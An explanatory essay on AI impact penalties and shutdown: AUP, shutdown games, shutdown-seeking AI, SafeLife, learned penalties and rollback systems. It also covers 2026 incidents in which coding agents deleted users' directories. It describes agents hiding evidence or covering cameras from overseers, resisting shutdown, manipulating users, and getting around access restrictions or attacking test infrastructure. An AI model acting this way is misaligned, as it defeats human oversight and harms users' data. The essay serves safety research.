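The table compares four designs, assuming that AUP counts both losses and gains and that the car is already moving when the agent takes over.

| Failure | Twenty billion questions, initial inaction | Relative reachability (losses only), initial inaction | AUP, initial inaction | AUP, stepwise with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight too high | idle | idle | idle | idle |
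| Weight too low | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous |
| Doing nothing crashes the car | dangerous: favours the crash | dangerous: allows steering but barely discourages lesser damage | dangerous: favours the crash | dangerous: favours the crash |
| Chaotic effects | little affected, because it compares probabilities | idle, or dangerous if designers lower the weight to compensate | depends on the auxiliary goals | depends on the auxiliary goals |
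| Model underestimates impact | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous |
| Agent builds a subagent | penalty still works | penalty on lost abilities still works | dangerous: the pair can gain power | dangerous: the pair can gain power |
| Agent delays the damage | dangerous if it happens after the episode | dangerous if it happens after the episode | dangerous if it happens after the episode | dangerous if it happens after the rollout |
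| Agent restricts its own options | no incentive | no incentive | can lower the penalty | can lower the penalty |

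## What if shutdown comes late, does harm or does not happen?

Some designs give an agent no reason to repair the damage it causes. If the impact penalty fails and leaves such an agent dangerous, these designs depend on people switching it off. But shutdown may come after most of the damage has happened, or never come, and stopping the agent halfway through a job can itself do harm.

### Stopping halfway through a job

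An agent juggling bombs does no damage as long as it keeps juggling. A penalty based only on the plan's final outcome would allow this, but switching the agent off partway through would be disastrous. Designers therefore want plans to be shutdown-safe, meaning that switching the agent off partway through does no harm. Such plans are also safer when ordinary accidents happen, because a plan that is harmless only when complete goes wrong if one step fails.

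AUP favors such plans because it scores each action as if the agent will do nothing afterward. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner gives the example of an agent that plans to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. To score the first action, the agent compares opening the door and then waiting two steps with waiting all three steps. To score the second, it compares opening the door, crossing the room and then waiting one step with opening the door and then waiting two. Each comparison includes a future in which the agent stops partway through its plan, roughly as it would if it were shut down.

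The total penalty therefore limits the harm an interruption can do. Let Fₖ be the predicted future if the agent carries out the first k actions of its plan and then does nothing, so that F₀ is the future if it never starts. The penalty for the k-th action, Pₖ, is the distance between Fₖ₋₁ and Fₖ. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour, so

distance(F₀, Fₖ) ≤ P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

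The left side is the effect of switching the agent off after k actions. If the agent predicts correctly and the penalties for the whole plan fit within the impact budget, no interruption can have an effect larger than the budget.

Suppose a pump keeps a cellar dry, and an agent earns 15 points for replacing it. The agent can remove the old pump before fitting the new one, or it can fit the new one first, which needs extra piping and loses it 2 points. If it removed the old pump and then stopped with no pump in place, the next rain would flood the cellar and do 20 points of damage. No rain falls while the agent works, and the penalty measures only water damage.

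| Penalty | Old pump out first | New pump in first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 13 |
| Final state only | 15 | 13 |
| Initial inaction at every step, no rollout | 15 | 13 |
| Initial inaction at every step, with rollout | −5 | 13 |
| Stepwise with rollout, losses only | −5 | 13 |
| Stepwise with rollout, losses and gains | −25 | 13 |

The agent chooses the safe order only when the design includes an inaction rollout, and either inaction baseline will do.

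Some jobs can't be done in a safe order. If the cellar has room for only one pump, the old one has to come out before the new one goes in, so the AUP agent leaves the old one in place, even if the swap would take a minute on a dry day. Turner lists this among his open questions, noting that some plans with little overall impact begin with a high-impact step and that an AUP agent has to carry them out in a roundabout way.

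His argument also assumes that standby and shutdown affect the outside world in much the same way, which may not be true. A robot steadying a ladder keeps holding it on standby, but might let go when the robot loses power. To cover this case, the rollout would have to simulate a loss of power instead of standby.

The experimental evidence for shutdown-safety is thin. In the grid world with the dog, the AUP agent passed only because few steps of the rollout remained when it entered the dog's path. A real shutdown at that moment could still leave it in the dog's way. Turner also acknowledges that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the end of an epoch approaches, so agents may save risky actions for last. In the same grid world, a version that learned by trial and error was further limited because it could not compare the results of waiting for more than one step.

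### Processes that outlast the agent

Switching an agent off does not necessarily stop what it has started. *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses an agent that paints a car with self-replicating nanomachines. A shutdown button stops the agent from acting further, but the machines it has already made may carry on. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an *abort button*, which requires the agent to build the machines so that it can stop them all at any time with very little further action.

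Turner leaves open whether an impact measure should require this. The rollout covers part of the problem. It predicts a future in which the agent does nothing and the machines keep running, so the agent incurs a penalty for whatever it expects them to do. But people are most likely to want to stop the machines when they do something the agent did not expect, and the penalty gives the agent little reason to prepare for that.

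Stepwise AUP can also penalize the agent heavily for obeying an abort button, as it does for shutting itself down on request, because obeying replaces a future full of machines with one that has none. People could avoid the problem with a button that stops the machines directly.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) count an AI system as shut down only if any subagents it has created have shut down too. Otherwise, an agent could hand its work to subagents and then switch itself off when told to. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that a system could keep influencing its environment through copies of itself.

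An abrupt switch-off can also be dangerous if the system runs something like an electricity network. Carey and Everitt think the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back to its user responsibly. But a handover takes several actions. If there would be a blackout without them, a stepwise penalty on gains and losses discourages the agent from preventing it.

### Noticing the damage in time

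The extra harm from a late shutdown depends on how the damage grows. A flood that does 10 points of harm an hour has done ten times as much after ten hours as after one. Nanomachines that double every hour are 512 times as numerous after ten hours as after one.

Late detection matters less if the agent avoids bad behavior. AUP encourages this by penalizing changes in the chance of shutdown, an effect Turner calls an *approval incentive*. The incentive depends on people committing in advance to leave the agent on until the epoch ends, the agent signals that its fail-safe has stopped it, or they see it behave badly.

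In the earlier figures for the 2018 theorem, the difference between staying on and certain shutdown carried a penalty of 5 points, while no task was worth more than 1. An act that raises the chance of shutdown by 10 percentage points therefore adds 0.5 points to the penalty. Ignoring other penalties, an agent that gains 0.05 points by cutting a corner will do so only if the chance of being caught and shut down is below 1%. Turner expects this effect to discourage many acts that people would dislike, without anyone having to list them.

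Critics replied that the incentive covers only what people can see. AUP does penalize some concealment. If the agent has already cut the corner and people are about to find out, hiding the evidence lowers the chance of shutdown, and the agent is penalized for that change. It does better by covering a camera beforehand, while it has nothing to hide, because the chance of shutdown may hardly change and nobody sees what it does next. Intent verification, which checks that each action serves the task, would stop the agent from covering the camera, but not from taking a route to its goal that no camera covers.

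If people would need longer than the rollout to react, the coming shutdown barely affects the penalty. The nine-step rollouts in the 2019 experiments may be too short, while the 2018 version covers a long enough period to include slower reactions.

"Approval incentive" is also a slightly misleading name, because the penalty applies to any change in the chance of shutdown. An agent that lowers this chance from 30% to 10% by doing visibly good work incurs a penalty of 1 point, as much as any task is worth. The penalty deters the agent from causing damage in view of people, but it also deters the agent from telling them about damage they have missed. If an agent has secretly flooded a storeroom and confessing would raise the chance of shutdown from 5% to 95%, confessing adds 4.5 points to the penalty.

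The incentive may also stop useful work. Critics pointed out that almost anything the agent does, apart from the one small act that sets the unit of impact, might make people slightly more likely to switch it off. If each useful action raises the chance of shutdown by 1 percentage point, twenty actions add a full point of penalty. The critics also noted that an agent guided by approval depends on people's values, whereas Turner wanted a measure that did not.

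### When nobody steps in

Shutdown may never happen if the agent resists it, and most objectives give an agent some reason to. According to Thorstad, most language models that researchers have tested accept shutdown when the instructions are clear, though a few have resisted. A draft code that Microsoft published in September 2026 would require its AI never to resist correction or shutdown (The Indian Express, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*).

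An agent that would accept shutdown can still run indefinitely if nobody tries to switch it off. Its behavior after a mistake then depends entirely on its penalty. The table compares an agent that has a reason to repair the damage with one that does not.

| Situation | Initial inaction baseline, penalty at every step | Stepwise AUP, losses and gains |
|---|---|---|
| The damage stays the same | removes it if it can | leaves it |
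| The damage spreads | tries to contain it | treats the spread as normal and incurs a penalty for containing it |
| The agent makes more mistakes | tries to repair each one | leaves each one, so the damage adds up |
| A repair makes things worse | has more reason to try again | does not attempt repairs |
| People have adapted to the damage | may destroy what they have built since | leaves it alone |

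Repair looks better if nobody is ever coming, but only if the agent's failures are partly due to luck. The flood in the repair-or-stop calculation does 10 points of harm an hour, and each failed repair does another 100. An agent that tries once an hour, with an independent 30% chance of success each time, fails 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times on average before it succeeds. With the extra hour of flooding, each failure adds 110 points, so the expected harm is about 257 points. If the agent leaves the flood alone, the harm passes that figure after 26 hours and keeps growing.

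But if the agent has misunderstood the drains, every attempt will fail and the harm will grow by 110 points an hour instead of 10. If the chance of such a misunderstanding is above 10/110, or about 9%, unlimited attempts will do more harm on average than leaving the flood alone, over a long enough period.

A limit on the number of attempts removes this problem, but designers would have to add it themselves. An agent that gives up after five failures adds at most 500 points of harm. After that, the flood does 10 points of harm an hour, the same as if the agent had never tried. If nobody comes, a few attempts with any chance of working are eventually better than none.

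That baseline also becomes less suitable the longer the agent runs. Turner objects that an agent using relative reachability ends up preserving opportunities from a course of events that the world left long ago, and he expects it to be "incredibly clingy". He compares the actual world and the comparison world to two non-parallel lines that keep getting farther apart.

A stepwise agent avoids this, but if its past penalties have stopped it, it starts work again when the next epoch begins. Turner suggests committing to switch off any agent that resumes after a long idle period. He proposes this to keep agents from saving harmful actions for the end of an epoch. It would also help here, but only if someone is monitoring the agent.

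### Conditions for a safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt set out conditions which guarantee that an agent people can switch off will do them no harm on average. Their example is a chatbot that tries to keep a user talking for as long as possible. It can manipulate the user's decision about whether to end the conversation, and it can ignore a request to stop by opening a new chat window. Carey calls formal models of such situations *shutdown games*.

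Let U be how well things go for the user, with 0 as a neutral outcome. The conditions are:

- *Obedience*: if the user requests shutdown, the agent and all its subagents shut down with probability 1.
- *Vigilance*: the user requests shutdown whenever, given what the user knows, the expected U is lower if the agent continues than if it shuts down.
- *Caution*: the expected U if the agent shuts down is at least 0.

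The proof is short. Whenever shutting down would be better than continuing, a vigilant user requests it and an obedient agent complies. So, on average, the user does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would be no worse than neutral.

For example, an agent might do 10 points of good on 80% of days and, if it keeps running, 100 points of harm on the other 20%. With these invented figures, removing any one condition can make the agent harmful overall.

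| Case | Good day | Bad day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| The agent ignores requests | 10 | −100 | −12 |
| People miss half the bad days | 10 | −50 | −2 |
| Shutting down does 120 points of harm | 10 | −100 | −12 |

In the last row, people see the harm but leave the agent running because switching it off would be worse. Carey and Everitt introduce caution to rule out this case, in which the agent avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

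The guarantee also requires people to be vigilant with probability 1. If they miss a tenth of the bad days in the example, the average is still 6 points. But if a bad day does 1,000 points of harm, the same lapse rate brings the average down to −12. Any lapse rate above zero is unsafe if the possible harm is large enough, and Carey and Everitt accept that constant supervision may be impractical.

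Another kind of agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. If it is cautious, it does no harm on average either, and it needs no supervision. However, it has to work out what people want, and it may not obey if they change their minds and simply want obedience.

Even the full set of conditions allows some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Vigilant people would let it continue because the good outweighs the harm.

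Impact penalties can help with some of these conditions. Carey and Everitt name AUP and the future-task method as ways to encourage caution without needing to know exactly what people value. Stepwise AUP that uses rollouts and counts gains also supports obedience, at least when people switch the agent off themselves. It does not ensure vigilance, and can discourage it by penalizing the agent for reporting damage.

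Other methods have different weaknesses. *Utility indifference* compensates the agent for the reward it would lose through shutdown, so it gains nothing by seeking or preventing a shutdown request. But because the agent acts as if no request will come, it may neglect equipment it would need only for shutting down, or build subagents that nobody can stop. *Causal indifference* makes the agent prepare for a request without trying to influence whether one comes. This removes the reason to build such subagents, but the agent still has no incentive to keep people properly informed.

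Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximizes the task reward subject to all their conditions. Designers could apply it directly only if they knew people's true utility function, and then they could have the agent maximize that function instead. Approximations may be good enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

### Making shutdown the agent's goal

If an agent switched itself off when it became dangerous, we would not have to rely on vigilant people. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. People make the AI useful by blocking shutdown until it has done some work. For example, they could lock a shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and offer the AI access in return for completed tasks.

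The obstacles also act as tripwires. If the AI learns to hack, it uses that dangerous ability to open the safe and switch itself off, without anyone having to notice. The AI also has little reason to keep gathering resources after it succeeds, since by then it has shut down and can't do anything. By contrast, an agent that wants a thousand paperclips may keep checking and making more in case it has miscounted.

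The main objection is that people switch off AIs that behave badly, so an AI whose goal is to be switched off has a reason to behave badly. A critic added that such an AI may prefer serious damage to minor damage because people are more likely to react to serious damage, though it might leave enough people able to operate the switch.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for shutting down, an AI that needs ten steps to finish its work expects 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 points. If frightening people into switching it off takes two steps, it expects 0.81 points, so it does that instead.

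Goldstein and Robinson suggest shutting down a misbehaving AI slowly. People would first cut its computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone or hasten its own shutdown, then wait before switching it off completely. With a delay of 20 steps, misbehaving earns the AI only 0.9²², or about 0.10 points, so it does better by working. This only works if people can restrict the AI quickly and resist switching it off completely while they deal with the damage.

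Goldstein and Robinson think failures would be safe enough for designers to learn from. If an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing images to get itself switched off, people can switch it off and change the next version's environment. Their view is reasonable for disturbing pictures, but not for an AI that causes a disaster on its first attempt. They recognize that an AI with access to a bomb might kill many people while destroying itself, and that an AI might also try to destroy its copies if it regards them as parts of itself.

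Training could also instill a goal slightly different from the intended one. An AI that learns to value pressing the shutdown button, rather than being shut down, has a reason to disconnect the button so it can keep pressing it. An AI that seeks only a temporary shutdown may first set up defenses to keep people from permanently disabling it while it is off.

An AI that has to make paperclips before it can shut down might also build other AIs (subagents) to help, and these might not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build safe ones, because it would face the same risks from unreliable subagents as human designers do. But its goal gives it no reason to care what the subagents do after it shuts down, so this argument applies only until then.

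An impact penalty could discourage destructive ways of getting switched off, but stepwise AUP is poorly suited to this because it penalizes an agent as heavily for causing its own shutdown as for preventing one. A penalty strong enough to prevent the damage could also stop the AI from opening the safe and pressing the button. A measure that ignores the agent's own abilities, such as twenty billion questions, would not have this problem.

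## Do these designs work outside small simulated worlds?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has worked in one much larger world, a game with billions of possible states, where it prevented between a quarter and nearly three quarters of side effects. Developers of language-model agents, which write and run computer commands, instead train the agents not to take particular harmful steps, keep records for undoing the agents' work, and stop agents that misbehave. These methods overlap with impact penalties but don't subtract points for how far the world is from a baseline.

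### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life. Each square of a grid is alive or dead, and what happens to it next depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid and creates or destroys cells. It can disturb a pattern just by approaching, because nothing appears or dies in the eight squares around it, and small disturbances can spread chaotically.

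The agent earns points for creating gray cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green cells don't affect its reward, and damage to green patterns counts as the side effect. The experimenters score this damage by comparing where the green cells are at the end of the game with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to this side-effect score, which isn't given to the agent.

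In the earlier grid worlds, AUP used up to thirty random goals, each of which gave every state its own reward. With billions of states, an agent could never learn to pursue such goals. Turner and colleagues therefore generated a single goal and trained the agent in three stages:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learns to compress what it sees into one number. That number becomes the reward for the auxiliary goal, although nobody chose what it should stand for.
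2. Over the next million steps, a second network learns how much of this reward the agent could collect after each possible action.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent practises its real task with the penalty switched on. The weight λ rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The penalty for taking action a in state s is

λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|

where Q is the second network's estimate. This is a stepwise baseline that counts both losses and gains.

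Turner and colleagues also prove that easily reversible acts receive only a small penalty. Suppose the agent can move between two states in either direction within k steps. If a goal's rewards lie between 0 and 1, its value in the two states can differ by at most (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ). The experiments used γ = 0.97, so moving a crate that the agent could put back in two steps changes the value of any such goal by at most 1.97, out of a possible 33.3.

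The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm but had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects under AUP | Reward under AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 28% of the unpenalized agent's | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalized agent's |

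Another agent lost points for every cell that differed from its starting state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little changed unless the agent acted, but it earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared without the agent causing them, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. The starting-state baseline had the same weakness in the sushi world.

The experimenters tested each agent in the same environments it had trained in, usually eight at a time. With more environments, side effects tended to increase, though AUP still caused fewer than the unpenalized agent. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP caused just over half of the unpenalized agent's side effects, rather than 28%, so the size of the benefit depends on the environments drawn. With a high enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

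It is also unclear why one meaningless goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But they were surprised that four or eight goals worked worse than one, because extra goals had helped in the grid worlds.

The SafeLife experiments don't show what an AUP agent does after a mistake. The score depends on the green cells at the end, so an agent that restored a pattern scores the same as one that never touched it. The experiments had no off-switch either. This version of AUP has no inaction rollouts, and grid-world agents without them disabled their off-switch unless the penalty weight was very high.

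Researchers still use AUP as a point of reference. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP directly protects the agent's own options, not the people its actions affect.

### Penalties learned from feedback

A random auxiliary goal contains no information about which changes people mind. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) get that information from people after deployment. In their main example, a robot has to push a box across a room as fast as it can, but its model of the room doesn't include the box dirtying the rug. People give feedback on some of its actions, and a statistical model extends their judgments to situations nobody has commented on, producing a penalty for each combination of state and action.

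Designers set a *slack*, the amount of task performance they will give up to avoid side effects, so they don't have to weigh this penalty against the task reward. The robot first works out the best it could do on its task, then looks for the least harmful plan within the slack. If the fastest route takes 20 steps and the fastest route around the rug takes 24, the robot needs a slack of at least 4 to avoid the rug. An algorithm finds this minimum by solving the task twice, the second time without any of the harmful actions.

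Saisubramanian and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback in two 15 × 15 grids. One contained the box and the rug, and in the other, a car splashed pedestrians if it drove fast through puddles. The penalty was 5 for mild harms and 10 for severe ones.

- *Corrections* needed the fewest samples. A person watches the robot, stops it before an unacceptable action and names a better one.
- *Approval* of randomly chosen actions greatly reduced harm after 500 answers, provided people also rejected mildly harmful actions.
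- *Demonstrations* did not always help, because the robot learned nothing about states the demonstrator never visited.

Feedback also worked poorly when the robot's description of the world left out the floor surface. Pushing the box then seemed sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless, for no reason the robot could detect.

Because a learned penalty doesn't need a comparison world, it gives the robot no general reason to prevent other people's changes. Like a stepwise penalty, it applies when the robot acts, so a robot that has dirtied the rug gains nothing by cleaning it. The experiments could not test cleaning, since the robot had no way to reverse any of the side effects.

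The method puts the task first and reduces harm only within the slack, meaning the loss in task performance it allows. This is reasonable when the harm is a dirty rug, but not when it is an injury. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that safety-critical effects may need a different order. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the order. The agent first rules out plans that are unacceptable for whoever it is supposed to care for, then uses its other objectives to choose among the remaining plans.

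### Changing the room instead of the robot

People can also make harm less likely by changing the agent's surroundings, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call *environment shaping*. The agent shows a person examples of the routes it intends to take. The person then picks the change with the largest reduction in harm after subtracting its cost.

Suppose the robot will cross a rug once, for a penalty of 5, and the rug covers 10 units of floor. At the costs used in the experiments, covering the rug with a protective sheet costs 0.2 per unit, or 2 in total, for a net benefit of 3. Removing the rug costs 0.4 per unit, or 4 in total, for a net benefit of 1, so the person covers it instead.

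The experimenters defined 24 possible modifications for the box-pushing room. Five example routes were enough to find a modification that prevented every side effect without changing the robot's route. In a driving world with potholes, ten routes were enough, but the car was allowed to do up to 25% worse on its task. When the person could try only four modifications in the driving world, some harm remained.

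Environment shaping works even when every route crosses the rug and a penalty could only make the robot stay where it is. But someone has to recognise the harm and control the environment, and a permanent change can cause new problems when the robot starts a different job.

Research on side effects has mostly tried to prevent them. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021), Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar compared ten methods, six of which targeted irreversible effects. They count an effect as reversible if anyone can undo it, so a robot's mark on a wall is reversible even if somebody else has to repaint the wall.

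### How often software agents do damage

An agent built on a language model might be asked to tidy a folder, then write commands and run them on a real computer. Doing nothing is easy to define for such an agent, because it means issuing no commands. Measuring its impact is much harder, because the state of the world includes every file, database and web service it can reach. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly dealt with reversibility in language-model agents by testing for risky actions, and much less by training agents to avoid them.

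Measured rates of harm depend heavily on the test. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents harmless requests that they can fulfil in either a safe or a harmful way. Four leading agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average. They completed 37.0% safely and 58.2% while causing the harm that the test was designed to detect, so about 61% of the completed tasks involved harm. The benchmark covers many kinds of harm, not just deletions. Its tasks are designed to elicit harm, so everyday rates may be much lower.

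OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate figures for destructive actions. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
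|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosed to outsiders | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| All misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Destructive actions were the rarest of these problems, but a payment may also be irreversible, and a leak can't be undone. Even with a rate of 0.0%, the model may still sometimes delete the wrong thing. Astra's rate of service disruptions was zero without the policy and 0.3% with it, which suggests that chance alone can change such small figures.

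### A deleted home directory

In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents and settings. He had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to do a cleanup in a mode that gives agents a lot of freedom. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent that was supposed to review the work got the folder's name wrong and ran a command to delete the whole directory. Shumer stopped the command partway through.

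Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions, according to a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026). They happened most often when users gave Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox to restrict what it could change and no second model to review its commands. The agent tried to redefine the variable that stores the home directory's location so it could use a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, said the model had deleted his entire production database, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*.

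The command the agent ran in Shumer's case deletes files without moving them to the trash, so recovering them generally requires an earlier backup. The database's summary doesn't include how much he recovered.

An impact penalty might not have prevented the deletion. If the agent expected to delete a temporary folder, it would have predicted a small impact and calculated a small penalty. A sandbox blocks changes outside the permitted folders regardless of what the agent expects. Stopping the agent partway through the deletion protected the remaining files but could not bring back the others, and without a backup the agent couldn't have restored them either.

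### Training against harmful steps

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during their work. It therefore trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the task, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the model scored 0.75 on a test of avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. The models also differ in other ways, so the simulated user may not account for the whole improvement.

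OpenAI used the same training for a later model and added instructions to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

An agent that reverts a user's edits behaves much like the one that knocks sushi off the belt. No impact penalty caused the reverting here, but a starting-state baseline would have encouraged it. OpenAI's reward encourages the agent to leave the edits in place, as a stepwise baseline would. But that reward covers one specific kind of change, while an impact penalty is supposed to cover changes that nobody thought of.

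*RLVP* (2026) is closer in form to an impact penalty. Its agents earn a reward for completing a task and lose points for harmful steps along the way, such as acting without checking a precondition, changing data before reading it, or repeating a request that someone has just refused. On simplified administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but took harmful steps. Agents also trained on the penalty succeeded about as often and almost never took such steps.

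On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold with no significant change in task success. The task success result is weaker evidence that the penalty leaves agents useful, because the small model tested rarely solved the tasks with or without it.

Suppose a completed task earns 1 point and changing a file without reading it loses 0.2. An agent that reads the file first gets 1 point, and one that doesn't gets 0.8. If the careless agent later restores the file, it still has 0.8, because the penalty is for the step and not for the state of the file. Like a stepwise impact penalty, this penalty teaches the agent to avoid mistakes but gives it no reason to correct them. Unlike an impact penalty, it covers only written rules that a program can check.

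Training of this kind is most useful if agents also avoid harm that the rules don't mention. OpenAI has some evidence that they do. It penalized GPT-6 Astra for cheating and unauthorized actions across many tasks, then gave it extremely difficult hacking exercises in which it could cheat by attacking the test's own infrastructure. Astra never made a substantial attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of runs. But in another new test, Astra still tried to get around warnings and access restrictions in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

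These penalties apply only during training, as AUP's did in SafeLife. Once deployed, the agent calculates no penalty and relies on the behaviour it has learned. If it makes a mistake, it might repair the damage, report it or carry on, depending on how that behaviour generalises to a situation it may never have encountered in training.

### Rolling actions back

Engineers can also make an agent's mistakes easier to undo. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of language-model agents that repair faults in cloud systems, the networks of machines that run online services. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the attempt if it makes things worse.

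To decide whether a repair has made things worse, STRATUS measures the severity of the system's condition:

severity = w₁ · (number of alerts) + w₂ · (broken service guarantees) + w₃ · (machines out of action)

The weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before each attempt, the repair agent records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent works backwards through a list of the changes and restores the recorded state.

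In one example from the paper, a repair installs faulty software and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30. STRATUS undoes the repair, and severity returns to 15. In another, severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, and STRATUS keeps the result. Chen and colleagues prove that the system never ends an attempt in a worse condition than when the fault was first detected. It can still get worse during an attempt, and customers could notice.

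The proof assumes that undoing restores the recorded state exactly. To help ensure this, STRATUS refuses any command it cannot reverse or replaces it with one it can. For example, if the agent asks to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup location instead.

STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 faults in one set of tests. The experimenters also tried two versions with fewer safeguards.

| Version | Faults fixed | Average time | Average cost |
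|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes a failed repair, then tries again | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Tries again without undoing | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Makes only one attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying hardly helped unless STRATUS first undid its previous attempt, which supports the worry that an agent can make a situation worse by repeatedly trying to fix it. But the sample is small, and all three versions used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that current agents far surpass. The percentages also measure how many faults STRATUS fixed, not how many of its own mistakes it undid.

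In a second set of tests, STRATUS fixed 9 of 18 faults. In eight problems, it relied on restarting the affected programs, which made the artificial faults disappear. Real faults often come back after a restart.

The severity check resembles an impact measure that uses a starting-state baseline, resets it before each attempt, and counts only losses. But STRATUS uses a fixed rule to decide when to undo, rather than subtracting severity from a reward, and the undo agent follows the list mechanically. A log of actions makes undoing possible, but the agent has no reason to use it unless a rule, a person or a reward provides one.

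The two approaches could work together. If the agent had a reliable undo system, an undiscounted relative reachability penalty that counts only losses would apply only to actions the system can't reverse, such as sending an email. The agent would then have a reason to move a file to a backup location instead of deleting it, but still no reason to restore the file afterward.

A log also covers only the actions it records. If it contains a deletion command but not the deleted files, it can show what went wrong but can't be used to restore anything. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) logs every action and message that passes through it and maps which steps depend on which others. When a step fails, it notifies the later steps that relied on it, and the agents then undo or replan that work. This reduces the danger of reversing a change that other work depends on, but only when the map includes that dependency.

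STRATUS avoids that danger by letting only one agent change the system at a time. Most software doesn't have this restriction. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a single task may change local files, a database and a web service, each of which restores earlier versions in its own way, if it can at all. Other agents may be changing the same data, and undoing one agent's work must not erase theirs. The paper proposes attaching an identifier to every change a task makes, so that a coordinating program can find and reverse them all. It describes coordinated rollback across such different systems as an unsolved problem.

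### Stopping the agent

OpenAI monitors what GPT-6 Astra does and how it reasons. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the monitor looks for warning signs, such as destructive changes that the user did not request, and can pause or end the agent's activity. Inside the company, a similar monitor alerts people, who can stop the work. Unlike an impact penalty, a monitor doesn't depend on the agent predicting its own effects correctly. But stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so people or a rollback system must repair any damage.

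Interrupting an agent can also cause damage. When Codex failed to apply an edit to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and recreated it. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* notes that this works if the agent finishes, but causes problems if someone interrupts it after the deletion or if the second step fails. The plan is therefore not shutdown-safe, and an impact penalty with inaction rollouts would discourage it. OpenAI planned to train later models not to do this and to limit risky sequences of edits in the meantime.

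None of these experiments compares repairing damage with stopping. One version of STRATUS did stop after a single attempt, but the experimenters measured only whether it had fixed the fault, not how much harm followed or how well engineers would have done if they had taken over. *Tracking State Footprints* lists as an open question when a system should roll back an agent's work and when it should let the agent repair it.
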